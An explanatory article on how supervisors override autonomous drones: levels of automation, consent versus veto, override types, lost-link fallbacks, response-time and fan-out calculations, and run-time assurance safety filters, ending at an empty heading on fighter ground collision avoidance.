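# Human override of autonomous drones and other cyber-physical systems, and how trust affects its use

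## How decisions are divided between an autonomous aircraft and its supervisor

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on physical things. Drones, self-driving cars and power plants are examples. In many of these systems, the software also makes decisions that a person would otherwise make. A system's autonomy is the share of decisions it makes and carries out without human approval. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define an autonomous system as a cyber-physical system to which a human has given "delegated and bounded authority" to decide and act.

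In practice, people usually limit an autonomous machine's decisions by settling in advance which choices it may make and by being able to take a choice back while it is working. A supervisor is a person who watches one or more autonomous systems and may intervene. An override is the supervisor's act of stopping, replacing or changing a decision that the machine has made or is carrying out.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of work in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A drone's supervisor mostly gives it goals and watches how it pursues them, rather than flying it herself. She rarely intervenes, and she can't predict when she will need to. The design of the aircraft's control system determines where she can intervene.

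### The layers of control in a drone

A small drone with four rotors falls unless something corrects its tilt many times a second. Software does this by adjusting the speed of each motor, which is called stabilisation. The next layer up is route following, in which software compares the drone's position with the next waypoint (a point on the map that the route passes through) and sends the stabilising layer commands to tilt or climb. Obstacle avoidance software uses cameras or range sensors to detect obstacles such as walls, then changes the route or stops the drone. The top layer is the choice of goals or targets, such as which building to inspect or, for an armed aircraft, what to fire at.

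Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* represents the control of an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop handles guidance and motion control, the next handles navigation, and the one around both manages the mission and payload. Each depends on the loops inside it, so if an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. A further loop monitors the health of the aircraft's systems. Obstacle avoidance has no loop of its own, but navigation includes keeping out of threat areas and no-fly zones.

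Cummings and Mitchell conclude that one person can control several drones only if the innermost loop is fully automatic. Flying even a single aircraft by hand takes so much attention that the operator has little left for the route and the payload.

A person normally acts at the top layer, sometimes at the route (by moving a waypoint, say), and almost never at stabilisation. Even a hobbyist with a joystick is usually telling the software which way to tilt the drone, and the software sets the motor speeds. A stop order is also an order to the lower layers. A supervisor who presses "stop" relies on the stabilising software to hold the drone in a hover, so the button will not help her if that software has failed.

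### Ten levels of automation

The layers show where in the machine a decision arises, but not how the person and machine divide it. To describe that division, most researchers still start from a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which is about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Each level of automation on the scale specifies which parts of a decision the machine takes and which the person keeps. The table paraphrases the wording now in common use.

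| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
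| 6 | Allows a limited time for objections, then acts | Can veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The scale's wording has changed slightly over time. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) points out that at the lowest levels of the original 1978 scale, a person does the whole job up to the point where a computer carries out the decision. That description fits a modern drone, where "manual" control still runs through the stabilising software.

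A level of automation describes a single decision, not a whole aircraft. In an experiment with four simulated drones, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), labelled one condition "manual" and matched it to level 1. The drones in that condition flew themselves, avoided collisions, spotted objects on the ground and photographed them. The only task participants did without help was classifying each object as friendly, enemy or neutral, so it would be misleading to call the whole drone "a level 1 system".

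Cummings and Mitchell make the same criticism of earlier multi-drone experiments, which assigned a single level of automation to all the control loops, so it was impossible to tell which piece of automation helped the operator and which hindered. In their own experiment, they held the automation of the two inner loops constant and varied only the help that operators received with the mission.

Other fields have their own scales, and the level numbers are not equivalent across them. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of underwater and aerial vehicles, presents Sheridan's scale alongside a separate autonomy chart that the researcher Clough devised for UAVs. Carmakers use the six levels of the engineering society SAE, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025)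 describes the middle levels as ranging from cars that steer and accelerate while a person watches continuously to cars that do all the driving in defined scenarios and hand control back when they need help. The SAE levels classify how much of the driving the car does, so they don't distinguish between a car that asks before it changes lane and one that changes lane unless the driver objects.

The classification most relevant to overrides comes from aviation. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) lists five levels of autonomy and distinguishes the upper three by how much the human can intervene. At the lowest of these, the human can monitor and intervene in every decision the system makes. At the next level, the human supervises only some decisions and can override the system when safety requires it, for instance after an alert. At the highest level, the human cannot override the system.

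### Splitting a decision into four functions

A single number describes even one decision only coarsely, because a decision has parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

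A drone that inspects walls for damage can record continuously without anyone's permission. Its image software can mark suspected cracks, which an engineer later confirms or deletes. The drone may need a supervisor's approval to fly closer to a crack, although the flying itself is entirely automatic. Such a drone is highly autonomous in sensing and flying, but much less so in deciding whether to move closer, which could bring it into contact with a building.

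Rebensky and colleagues read the 2000 model as advice to automate the acquisition and analysis of information heavily, but to automate decisions and actions less when a mistake could do serious harm. This is a sensible default, but a supervisor who relies on information filtered by software can consider only what the software passes on. If the image software does not mark a crack, for example, she will not receive a request for approval.

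A more basic objection to the ten levels is that they form a single scale, on which each step up gives more control to the computer and takes the same amount from the person. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so designers can and should aim for a lot of both. A drone that holds its own position in gusty wind is more automated than one that a pilot has to steady by hand, and it is also easier to stop exactly where the supervisor wants it. The objection is right about that case, but it has less force for a single decision under time pressure, where the machine must either wait for the person or act without them.

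### Consent, veto and the loop

The most important boundary on the scale lies between levels 5 and 6. Under consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, as at level 5. Under veto, the machine acts unless a person objects (level 6), or acts and lets the person reverse it (level 7). These are also called management by consent and management by exception in some of the literature.

Consent and veto arrangements differ in what the drone does when the supervisor does not respond. If, for example, she is on the telephone, has misread the screen, or has lost the command link (the radio or network connection that carries her orders to the drone and its reports back), the drone takes the proposed action under veto but not under consent.

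Requiring the supervisor's consent is safer when the proposed action is more dangerous than waiting, as with firing a weapon. But waiting can also be dangerous. A drone that needs permission to leave a narrow courtyard stays there, using up its battery, until the supervisor responds. When waiting is the greater danger, it is better to design the drone to move away without approval.

Researchers use the word "veto" both for stopping an action before it happens and for correcting a decision afterwards. Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person supervising four armed UAVs. In their most automated condition, which they matched to level 6, a box appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing action, and the operator could use it to stop the action. Rebensky and colleagues matched their veto condition to level 7. In that condition, the drone classified an object and filed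 the case as solved, and the participant could then reopen the case and change the label.

A looser vocabulary, common in policy and military writing, places the human in, on or out of the loop. Hobbs and Li define the terms as follows:

- **In the loop:** the system takes no action without a human's approval. This suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory.
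- **On the loop:** the system acts independently while a human receives status updates and gives guidance. This suits situations in which human decisions may be too slow, or in which nobody needs to approve every step.
- **Out of the loop:** the system observes and acts by itself, perhaps after some initial guidance. This may suit places where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

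These categories match the ten levels only roughly. Levels 1 to 5 put the person in the loop, levels 6 and 7 put her on the loop, and level 10 leaves her out of the loop. Levels 8 and 9 are harder to place, because a supervisor who gets a report only when she asks, or when the machine's rules require one, has little information to supervise with. Rebensky and colleagues classed levels 8 to 10 as acting without the human in the loop and left them out of their experiment.

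### One supervisor and four inspection drones

Suppose one supervisor sits in a van, watching on a screen as four drones inspect the outer walls of occupied apartment buildings. (The figures here are illustrative.) Each drone stabilises itself, follows a planned route six metres from the wall, and avoids obstacles without the supervisor's input. Its software also looks for damage. The third drone's software has just marked a possible crack under a balcony, and either the supervisor or the software must decide whether the drone should leave its route and move to within two metres of the wall for a better picture.

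| Level | Who decides | What happens if the supervisor is busy with another drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The supervisor. The drone recommends going closer, and she has to enter the new route herself. | The drone stays on its route. |
| 5 | The supervisor. The drone has the manoeuvre ready and flies it once she approves. | The drone stays on its route. |
| 6 | The drone, unless she objects within ten seconds. | The drone goes in when the ten seconds are up. |
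| 7 | The drone. It goes in and reports that it has done so, and she can order it back. | The drone goes in, and is beside the balcony when she reads the report. |

Moving from level 4 to level 5 saves the supervisor work and leaves the decision with her. At level 6 the drone can act without her approval. At level 7 she can override it only by undoing what it has already done. She can correct a photograph's label an hour later, but she can't undo a collision with the balcony.

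The main reason to go beyond level 5 near occupied buildings is that the supervisor has four drones to oversee. If each drone asks for approval every 40 seconds, she gets a request every ten seconds on average, all day, and for each one she has to study a picture and judge a wall. At level 6 she can let routine cases go ahead without approving them and focus on the doubtful ones, provided she can tell which ones are doubtful.

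At level 6, the supervisor has "a restricted time" to object, but the scale doesn't specify how long. If the fourth drone announces that it will finish its wall in two minutes and then start on the school next door, she has time to look at a map, remember that the children are outside at this hour, and refuse. But suppose the second drone's obstacle software mistakes a glass front for open air, and the drone announces a new path through it. If the glass is six metres away and the drone is flying at three metres per second, she has two seconds to veto the path. Both drones operate at level 6, and in both cases the supervisor would accurately be described as "on the loop".

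## What an override is, and whether it can arrive in time

A supervisor who sees a drone heading for a glass-fronted building can veto its path, send it somewhere else, fly it herself, order it to hover or come home, or cut its motors. All of these are overrides, but they enter the aircraft's control system at different layers and fail for different reasons. They also take time, so an override is effective only if the supervisor can notice the need for it, decide on it and complete it before the harm occurs.

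### Five ways to override a drone

For every order from the ground, the supervisor moves a stick or clicks a button, and the ground station turns this into a message and sends it over the command link to a receiver on the aircraft. The receiver passes it to the flight controller, a small computer that runs the stabilising and navigation software. The flight controller works out how fast each motor should turn, and a circuit for each motor supplies the current. The five kinds of override differ in how much software the message passes through before it reaches the motors.

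Refusing a proposed action requires the least change in what the aircraft is doing. The mission software drops the proposal and continues with the current plan, so the motors keep doing what they were doing. Under consent, silence counts as a refusal, so the supervisor doesn't need a working link, but under veto, her message has to arrive before the time for objections runs out. She can refuse only actions the drone has announced, so a refusal can't stop a drone that is already flying towards a hazard on a route she approved earlier.

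She can instead redirect the goal, for example by moving a waypoint. The navigation software then computes a new route, and the stabilising software tilts the aircraft to follow it. If the drone's position estimate is off by ten metres, it will fly smoothly to the wrong place. The software may also reject the order. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot used on many small drones, describes checks that prevent a mission from starting if, for instance, its route conflicts with a geofence (a virtual boundary around the permitted area). Redirecting is also slow, because the supervisor has to work out where the drone should go.

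Taking manual control bypasses the mission and the route. The supervisor's stick movements go to the stabilising software as commands to tilt, turn or climb. But the drone must first switch to a mode that accepts stick input, and a supervisor under pressure can easily miss this step. For example, the PX4 autopilot holds the drone in place for a few seconds before most of its automatic emergency actions so that the supervisor can intervene. Moving the sticks during this hold has no effect, and the supervisor has to change the flight mode with a switch or from the ground station. Once in manual control, the supervisor also needs an up-to-date view of the drone's surroundings to correct its path continuously.

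The fourth kind of override is to order a safe fallback, such as hovering, landing or returning home. The supervisor only has to press one button and doesn't have to plan a route. But she relies on more of the aircraft's software than she would when flying by hand, and a fault in that software may be why she is intervening. A drone also can't return home without an estimate of its position. When a multi-rotor drone loses that estimate, PX4 switches it to a mode that holds its height but not its horizontal position, so it can drift in the wind. Landing may also be unsafe, for example if the drone is over a canal.

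Ending the flight involves the least software. A kill switch makes the flight controller stop all the motors at once, and the drone falls. By default, the motors restart if the pilot flips the switch back within five seconds, but a drone that loses its motors at a height of 40 metres hits the ground in about three seconds. Flight termination, a related action, turns off the software controllers and sets every output to a preset value, which can release a parachute. PX4's developers leave flight termination disabled by default because of the danger. The autopilot also has an ordinary switch for starting and stopping the motors, but ignores it during flight in autonomous modes, so a supervisor can't use it to stop the motors in an emergency.

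All of these overrides, except a refusal under consent, need both a radio link and a working flight controller. Some aircraft therefore carry a separate device that can trigger the parachute without waiting for the autopilot to detect a fault.

### Why stopping is harder in the air

In most cars, pressing the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels. The driver's foot supplies some of the force, so if the engine fails, the brakes still work, though they need a harder push. A stopped car needs no further control to stay where it is. Some places are dangerous to stop in, such as a level crossing or the fast lane of a motorway, but these are exceptions and the driver can usually see them.

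In industrial plants, an emergency trip is a button or an automatic signal that shuts a process down. Engineers commonly design it so that the plant can run only while current flows through the trip circuit. When the current stops, springs close the fuel valves or, in many nuclear reactors, magnets release the control rods. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, but so does a cut cable, so many faults in the trip itself also stop the plant. Stopping is usually the right first move, but it has its own hazards. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and its operators have to keep cooling it.

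This design doesn't suit a drone, because its motors must keep running to hold it up. If a lost signal cut the motors, every radio dropout would cause a crash. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so when its operator orders it to hold, it flies in circles.

For a multi-rotor drone, the closest equivalent to braking is an order to hover, which works only with a charged battery, working motors, sound stabilising software and a good position estimate. Unlike a stopped car, a hovering drone is still flying and has to land before its battery runs out, so the order only gains the supervisor some time. PX4 describes a common arrangement in which the autopilot warns the user at one battery level, flies the drone home at a lower one, and lands it immediately, wherever it is, at a third, still lower level.

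### What a drone does when the command link fails

A drone can lose its radio link when buildings block the signal, it flies out of range, or other transmitters interfere. Its response then depends on settings that its operator chose before take-off.

The autopilot must first establish that the link is broken. It can only detect that messages have stopped arriving, so it runs a timer from the last one. If a pilot was flying by hand, the drone keeps following the pilot's last stick command until the timer runs out. PX4 advises keeping the timeout short for this reason. With a half-second timeout, a drone flying forward at 15 metres per second travels another 7.5 metres in that time.

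By default, the autopilot then puts the drone into hold for a set number of seconds, during which the link may recover. If it doesn't, the drone carries out its pre-programmed fallback. The operator can choose in advance between holding, returning, landing, stopping the motors and terminating the flight, or can switch the response off. She can also exempt particular flight modes, so that a drone on a planned mission, for example, carries on without contact. If several faults occur together and their settings require different actions, the autopilot takes the most severe one.

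These delays can be long. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a settings page from a drone manufacturer, gives a default of 60 seconds without the data link before the aircraft turns for home. At 15 metres per second, an aircraft covers 900 metres in that time. Waiting makes sense because brief dropouts are common on long flights, and a drone that turned back at each one might never finish its route. But a longer wait also extends the period in which nobody can correct a mistake.

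No fallback is right everywhere. Suppose one of the inspection drones loses its link while two metres from a wall and underneath a balcony. If its fallback is to return home, and it begins by climbing to a preset height, it could hit the balcony. Hovering would be better, at least until the battery ran low. Over open fields, with a clear route home, returning would usually be better. The operator has to choose a fallback without knowing where the drone will be when the link fails.

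Whatever she chooses, the drone has to carry it out alone. Without any autonomy, it would either fall or fly straight on at the first dropout. Every remote aircraft therefore needs some autonomy that nobody can override while the link is down. Its supervisor can write the instructions beforehand, but she can't change them until the link recovers. During that time she is out of the loop, in Hobbs and Li's sense, even if she normally approves every action. This matters most for armed drones, whose links an enemy has good reason to jam.

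Part 108, a proposed US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for handling lost links, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

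### The time condition

When the link is working, an override succeeds only if the whole chain from the supervisor's eye to the drone's motion fits into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to manoeuvre < time to harm

Suppose that a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 120 metres away, and that it can brake at 4 metres per second squared. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) If nobody does anything, it will hit the obstacle in eight seconds. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 225 / 8, which is about 28 metres. It must therefore start braking within the next 92 metres, so the order has to arrive within 6.1 seconds. For a distance d, a speed v and a deceleration a, the limit is:

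latest arrival of the order = d / v − v / 2a

The second term, the manoeuvre's share of the eight seconds, is 1.9 seconds here. That is how long the drone would take to cover the last 28 metres at full speed. Braking over that distance takes 3.75 seconds because the drone slows down, but using that figure in the sum would wrongly make the override seem too late.

Suppose the supervisor takes 2.5 seconds to notice the problem, 1.5 seconds to understand it, and one second to decide and press the button, and the link adds half a second. Her order takes effect after 5.5 seconds, and the drone stops about nine metres short of the obstacle. The table shows the results for the same supervisor at other speeds.

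| Speed | Braking distance | Order must arrive within | Result if it takes 5.5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 10.8 s | Stops with 52 m to spare |
| 15 m/s | 28 m | 6.1 s | Stops with 9 m to spare |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 3.5 s | Hits the obstacle at about 18 m/s |
| 25 m/s | 78 m | 1.7 s | Hits the obstacle before the order arrives |

The person takes the same time to respond in every row. A faster drone leaves her less time because it reaches the obstacle sooner and its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Raising the speed by a third, from 15 to 20 metres per second, cuts the time she has by more than 40%. She can stop the drone in time at speeds up to 16 metres per second. At 20, the drone is ten metres from the obstacle when her order arrives, and it crashes almost as hard as if she had done nothing.

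The formula also gives a shorter deadline for the glass front example. That drone was six metres from the glass and flying at three metres per second, so the supervisor seemed to have two seconds to veto the path. If the drone can brake at the same rate as the one in the table, she has 1.6 seconds.

Climbing over an obstacle or turning past it may take less room than braking, but having to choose between manoeuvres adds to the supervisor's decision time.

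This calculation should use the supervisor's slow response times rather than her typical one. If she usually needs 5.5 seconds but takes seven seconds on one occasion in ten, then a drone flying at 15 metres per second will crash on one occasion in ten.

### How long people and links really take

Link delay is usually the smallest part of the total and the easiest to measure. RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, has estimated that a drone's command link can achieve a one-way delay of 0.226 seconds through ground stations and 0.72 seconds through a geostationary satellite. In practice the delay can be longer, especially when the signal takes a long path through a network. AURA Network Systems tested its own link by relaying a remote pilot's voice through a drone to a mock air traffic control station, and reported that the delay met the RTCA standard.

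When a supervisor relies on the drone's camera, the video takes time to reach her and her order takes time to travel back. Together, the two trips take about 0.45 seconds through ground stations, close to the half-second in the worked example, and 1.44 seconds through a satellite. With the satellite delay, the supervisor in that example would need 6.4 seconds in all, more than the 6.1-second limit at 15 metres per second.

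Much smaller delays affect people flying by hand, because they constantly react to the results of their last movement. In *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control*, Singh (2025) tested delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds on pilots with different levels of experience while recording their brain activity. Longer delays made the task more mentally demanding. A tenth of a second hardly matters for a single order to hover, so a link good enough for ordering a fallback may still be poor for manual control.

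People can respond quickly when someone prompts them. In one simulation, drone pilots took an average of 2.5 seconds to give a spoken reply to common commands from air traffic controllers, such as a change of altitude. That figure doesn't include the time a pilot would need to notice a problem unprompted or to change the aircraft's course or altitude.

How quickly a person will notice a problem is harder to predict. In an experiment reported in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems at the side of the screen. They either steered the robot themselves or gave it a series of waypoints to follow. The robot sometimes got stuck. When there was no alert, people were significantly slower to notice and help a stuck robot if it had been following waypoints. The waypoints had freed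 them to do more arithmetic, so they were looking at that when the robot got stuck. An audible alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

The longest delays come from Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, which uses the same simulation of four armed drones as their study of operators' scheduling strategies. They measured three kinds of waiting:

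| What the drone was waiting for | Average wait |
| --- | --- |
| The operator, who had selected it, to work out and send a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator to finish with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The operator to realise that it needed attention | 263.7 seconds |

A drone counted as unnoticed when it needed attention and the operator was doing nothing else. Typically, the operator had forgotten to arm and fire, leaving the drone circling, or had let it fly into a threat area.

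These figures don't transfer directly to real flights, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time, only 12 people took part, and most of the problems required replanning rather than a quick stop. The waits also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds for the unnoticed problems. But the order of the three figures is still informative. The operators lost far more time before they recognised a problem than they spent solving it, so a faster link or a better button would have made little difference to them.

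### One supervisor, several drones

An override has a harder deadline to meet when the supervisor has other aircraft to look after. The usual starting point for working out how many she can handle is a formula in Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it goes on working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working well again. The number of robots that one person can run at once is called the fan-out:

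fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each inspection drone can operate for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it. (These figures are also illustrative.) Each drone's cycle lasts 75 seconds and takes 15 seconds of the supervisor's time, so she can handle five drones (60 / 15 + 1 = 5). She finishes with the fifth just as the first needs her again.

With five drones, then, she is always busy, and any emergency has to wait. In the example of the obstacle 120 metres away, she needed 5.5 seconds and had 6.1, so she can start no more than about 0.6 seconds late. If she always finishes a 15-second task before turning to the next drone, an emergency at a random moment has about one chance in 25 of falling close enough to the end of a task for her to respond in time. With four drones, she has 15 free seconds in every cycle, and her chance of saving a drone that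 she isn't already dealing with rises to a little over one in four. She could improve her chances by dropping her current task, but only if she noticed the emergency through an alarm or a glance at the right screen, and she would leave another drone without the help it needed.

The safe number of drones is therefore lower than the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. On that basis, the supervisor should have three drones, which take up 60% of her time, rather than four, which would take up 80%.

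Drone users' own estimates may be close to this. For *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed videos of simulated package deliveries to ten people who had a drone licence or at least ten hours of flying experience. The participants did not rate the workload significantly higher for 12 drones than for six. Six drones may already have been too many, and one participant said that "four is the cutoff". This is weak evidence, though, because the participants only watched and never had to rescue a drone.

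Cummings and Mitchell's main objection to the original formula is that it assumes a person who responds instantly. A drone in trouble may have to wait while the supervisor deals with another, or because she hasn't realised that it needs her. They add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits five seconds in a queue and another ten seconds before the supervisor notices it, her capacity falls from five drones to three: 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3. The interaction time already includes the time she takes to work out a solution, so it isn't added again.

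When Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to the busier sessions of their experiment, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the help the software gave. It fell by 36% under the veto arrangement, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected. Those operators had the least to do but still overlooked drones that needed their attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

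One form of help, software that warned operators of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, made matters worse. The operators who had it spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of their four drones and, in the busier sessions, could not control them effectively. A tool meant to prevent overload can thus delay an override if using it takes attention away from the aircraft.

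Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected figure as an upper limit on how many drones a person can control, not a forecast. The limit applies only under conditions like those in which the waiting times were measured. Their operators had four drones each. With eight, the queues would probably be longer, so a researcher would have to measure the waiting times again before using the formula.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can increase neglect time by slowing a robot down, which may make it worse at its job. Neglect time also depends on the user, since someone who doesn't trust a robot will step in much sooner. More autonomy doesn't always save attention, because a robot that can work alone for longer may need instructions so elaborate that writing them takes up all the time gained.

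A later paper, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. Activity time is easier to observe, but it is an even poorer measure of safety. A drone may need no commands for ten minutes while it flies past occupied balconies, and its supervisor would still be unwise to ignore it.

All of these formulas use averages and treat the drones as independent, but emergencies often happen at the same time. A gust that pushes one drone towards a wall will probably push the other three as well, because they are flying around the same buildings. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds for each drone, she reaches the last one after 45 seconds. A drone six metres from a wall can't wait that long, so it must be able to keep its distance without her.

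## When the machine should be able to overrule the person

A drone that keeps its distance from a wall while its supervisor is busy acts without her. A drone that keeps its distance after she has ordered it closer acts against her. Engineers give aircraft both kinds of authority, and the usual argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Some harms arrive faster than a person can react.
2. The machine can detect those harms reliably.
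3. The machine's response is safe even if the alarm was false.
4. So the machine should act without waiting for the person, and against her orders if necessary.

### Testing the argument

The claim about speed is the easiest to defend. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and radioed three times for him to recover. The order was right, but only the unconscious student could carry it out. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

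Machines can detect some harms more reliably than others. The ground is fixed and mapped, so a computer that knows an aircraft's position and speed can predict a crash well. Glass fronts are harder, because if a drone's obstacle sensor fails to detect the glass, any safety software that uses the same sensor will miss it too. A detector can also err in two ways, by missing a real danger or by raising a false alarm, and making it more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues compare lifts with fighter jets. A lift door that fails to detect a person can injure them, while a false alarm at worst makes passengers take the stairs, so designers accept false alarms. In a fighter, a false alarm interrupts the mission, so designers accept very few.

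Whether the machine's response is safe after a false alarm depends on the action and the place. A drone that hovers needlessly in open air loses a few seconds of battery. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a drone that climbs to avoid an imaginary obstacle may hit the balcony above it.

Even where all three premises hold, they show only that the machine should act when the person hasn't responded, not that it should overrule a person who has seen the hazard and decided to go on. A pilot who is landing flies towards the ground on purpose, and an inspector may need a drone to touch a wall. To justify overruling them, a designer needs the further premise that an order that leads into danger is almost always a mistake, or comes from someone who shouldn't be giving orders.

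Some researchers accept this further premise. Virginia Tech's *Trusted Real-Time Discrimination and Override of Unsanctioned UAV Behavior* is a project to build monitors for drones in hardware, which is harder to tamper with than software. The monitors check the supervisor's commands as well as the sensor data, because the threats include malware and "rogue operators". The project's description calls them "a trustworthy replacement for human oversight". But a mathematical proof can show only that a monitor enforces its written rules, not that the rules suit every situation. A rule against flying within two metres of a person would protect people on balconies, but it would also stop a drone from lowering a lifebuoy to a swimmer.

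### Run-time assurance

The standard way to give a machine this authority is run-time assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor takes control away from a complex controller when the system is about to break a safety limit. Its most common form has four parts. The primary controller does the ordinary work. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it safe. The monitor tracks the state of the aircraft and the primary controller's commands. The backup controller always has a safe response ready, such as a stop or a climb. A switch selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

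Engineers like this arrangement because they can concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor, the backup and the switch. Those checks don't get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat them every time they update that controller. This matters most for learned controllers, since nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying such controllers, and ASTM has published a standard for using it on drones.

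The monitor has to predict collisions, because if it only checked for contact it would always act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is still in what they call the constraint set, the set of states that break no rule. But it can't stop in time, so it is outside the safe set, the smaller set of states from which the vehicle can go on obeying the rules.

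A backup also has to end in a safe state, such as a hover for a multi-rotor drone or a circle clear of obstacles for a fixed-wing one.

The designer must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed. If the primary controller is still steering toward a wall, the two may swap control many times a second, which wears out parts and makes the motion jerky. A latched system keeps control until a separate condition is met. For example, it may have to complete the manoeuvre, or a person may have to assess the problem and hand control back.

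Run-time assurance has drawbacks, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would do the job. It adds parts that can fail, requires more testing, and gives attackers more targets. Several monitors on one aircraft can also conflict. For instance, a drone may have to cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground, so someone has to decide beforehand which limit matters more.

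### A safety filter on the braking drone

A safety filter is a form of run-time assurance that changes the command only as much as safety requires, whereas a switch replaces the whole command. At each moment, the filter takes the command the person or primary controller requested and picks the closest one that keeps a safety margin from shrinking too fast.

For the drone flying towards an obstacle in the earlier example, a natural margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the strongest braking available, the margin is:

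h = d − v² / 2a

If the requested acceleration is u₀, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

choose u to minimise (u − u₀)², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The constant k sets how quickly the drone may use up its margin. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as the margin does, so the margin never becomes negative. Engineers call a function such as h a control barrier function if some available command can always satisfy the condition.

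At a steady speed, h falls by v metres every second, so the filter does nothing until k × h has dropped to v. Suppose, again for illustration, that k is 1 per second and the drone is flying at 15 metres per second with braking of 4 metres per second squared. The filter begins to act when the margin is 15 metres. The stopping distance is another 28 metres, so the drone is then 43 metres from the obstacle. The braking is slight at first, but reaches 2.4 metres per second squared after one second and 3.2 after two, and the drone slows almost to a halt about ten centimetres short of the obstacle. A real filter would subtract a buffer from d to allow for errors.

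With this setting, the filter starts braking 5.1 seconds into the example. The supervisor's order takes effect at 5.5 seconds, so the filter would intervene before she does, even when she was about to deal with the problem herself. Setting k to 2 makes the filter brake later and more sharply.

| Speed | Distance at which the filter starts braking (k = 2) | Time elapsed | The supervisor's order, at 5.5 s |
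| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 17.5 m | 10.3 s | Arrives first, so the filter has nothing to do |
| 15 m/s | 36 m | 5.6 s | Arrives just before the filter acts |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 3.0 s | Arrives too late to prevent a crash |
| 25 m/s | 91 m | 1.2 s | Arrives after the crash |

The filter therefore leaves the obstacle to her at the two lower speeds, and stops the drone in time at the two higher ones.

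The filter's protection is limited by the drone's sensors and by its model of the drone, though. If the range sensor reaches 40 metres, no filter can protect the drone above about 18 metres per second, because it would need more than 40 metres to stop. Or suppose a heavy payload cuts the real braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, and the filter's model isn't updated. At 15 metres per second the drone now needs 37.5 metres to stop, but the filter intervenes only when 36 metres remain. Engineers guard against this by assuming weak brakes and adding buffers, which make the filter act earlier than it usually needs to.

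### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

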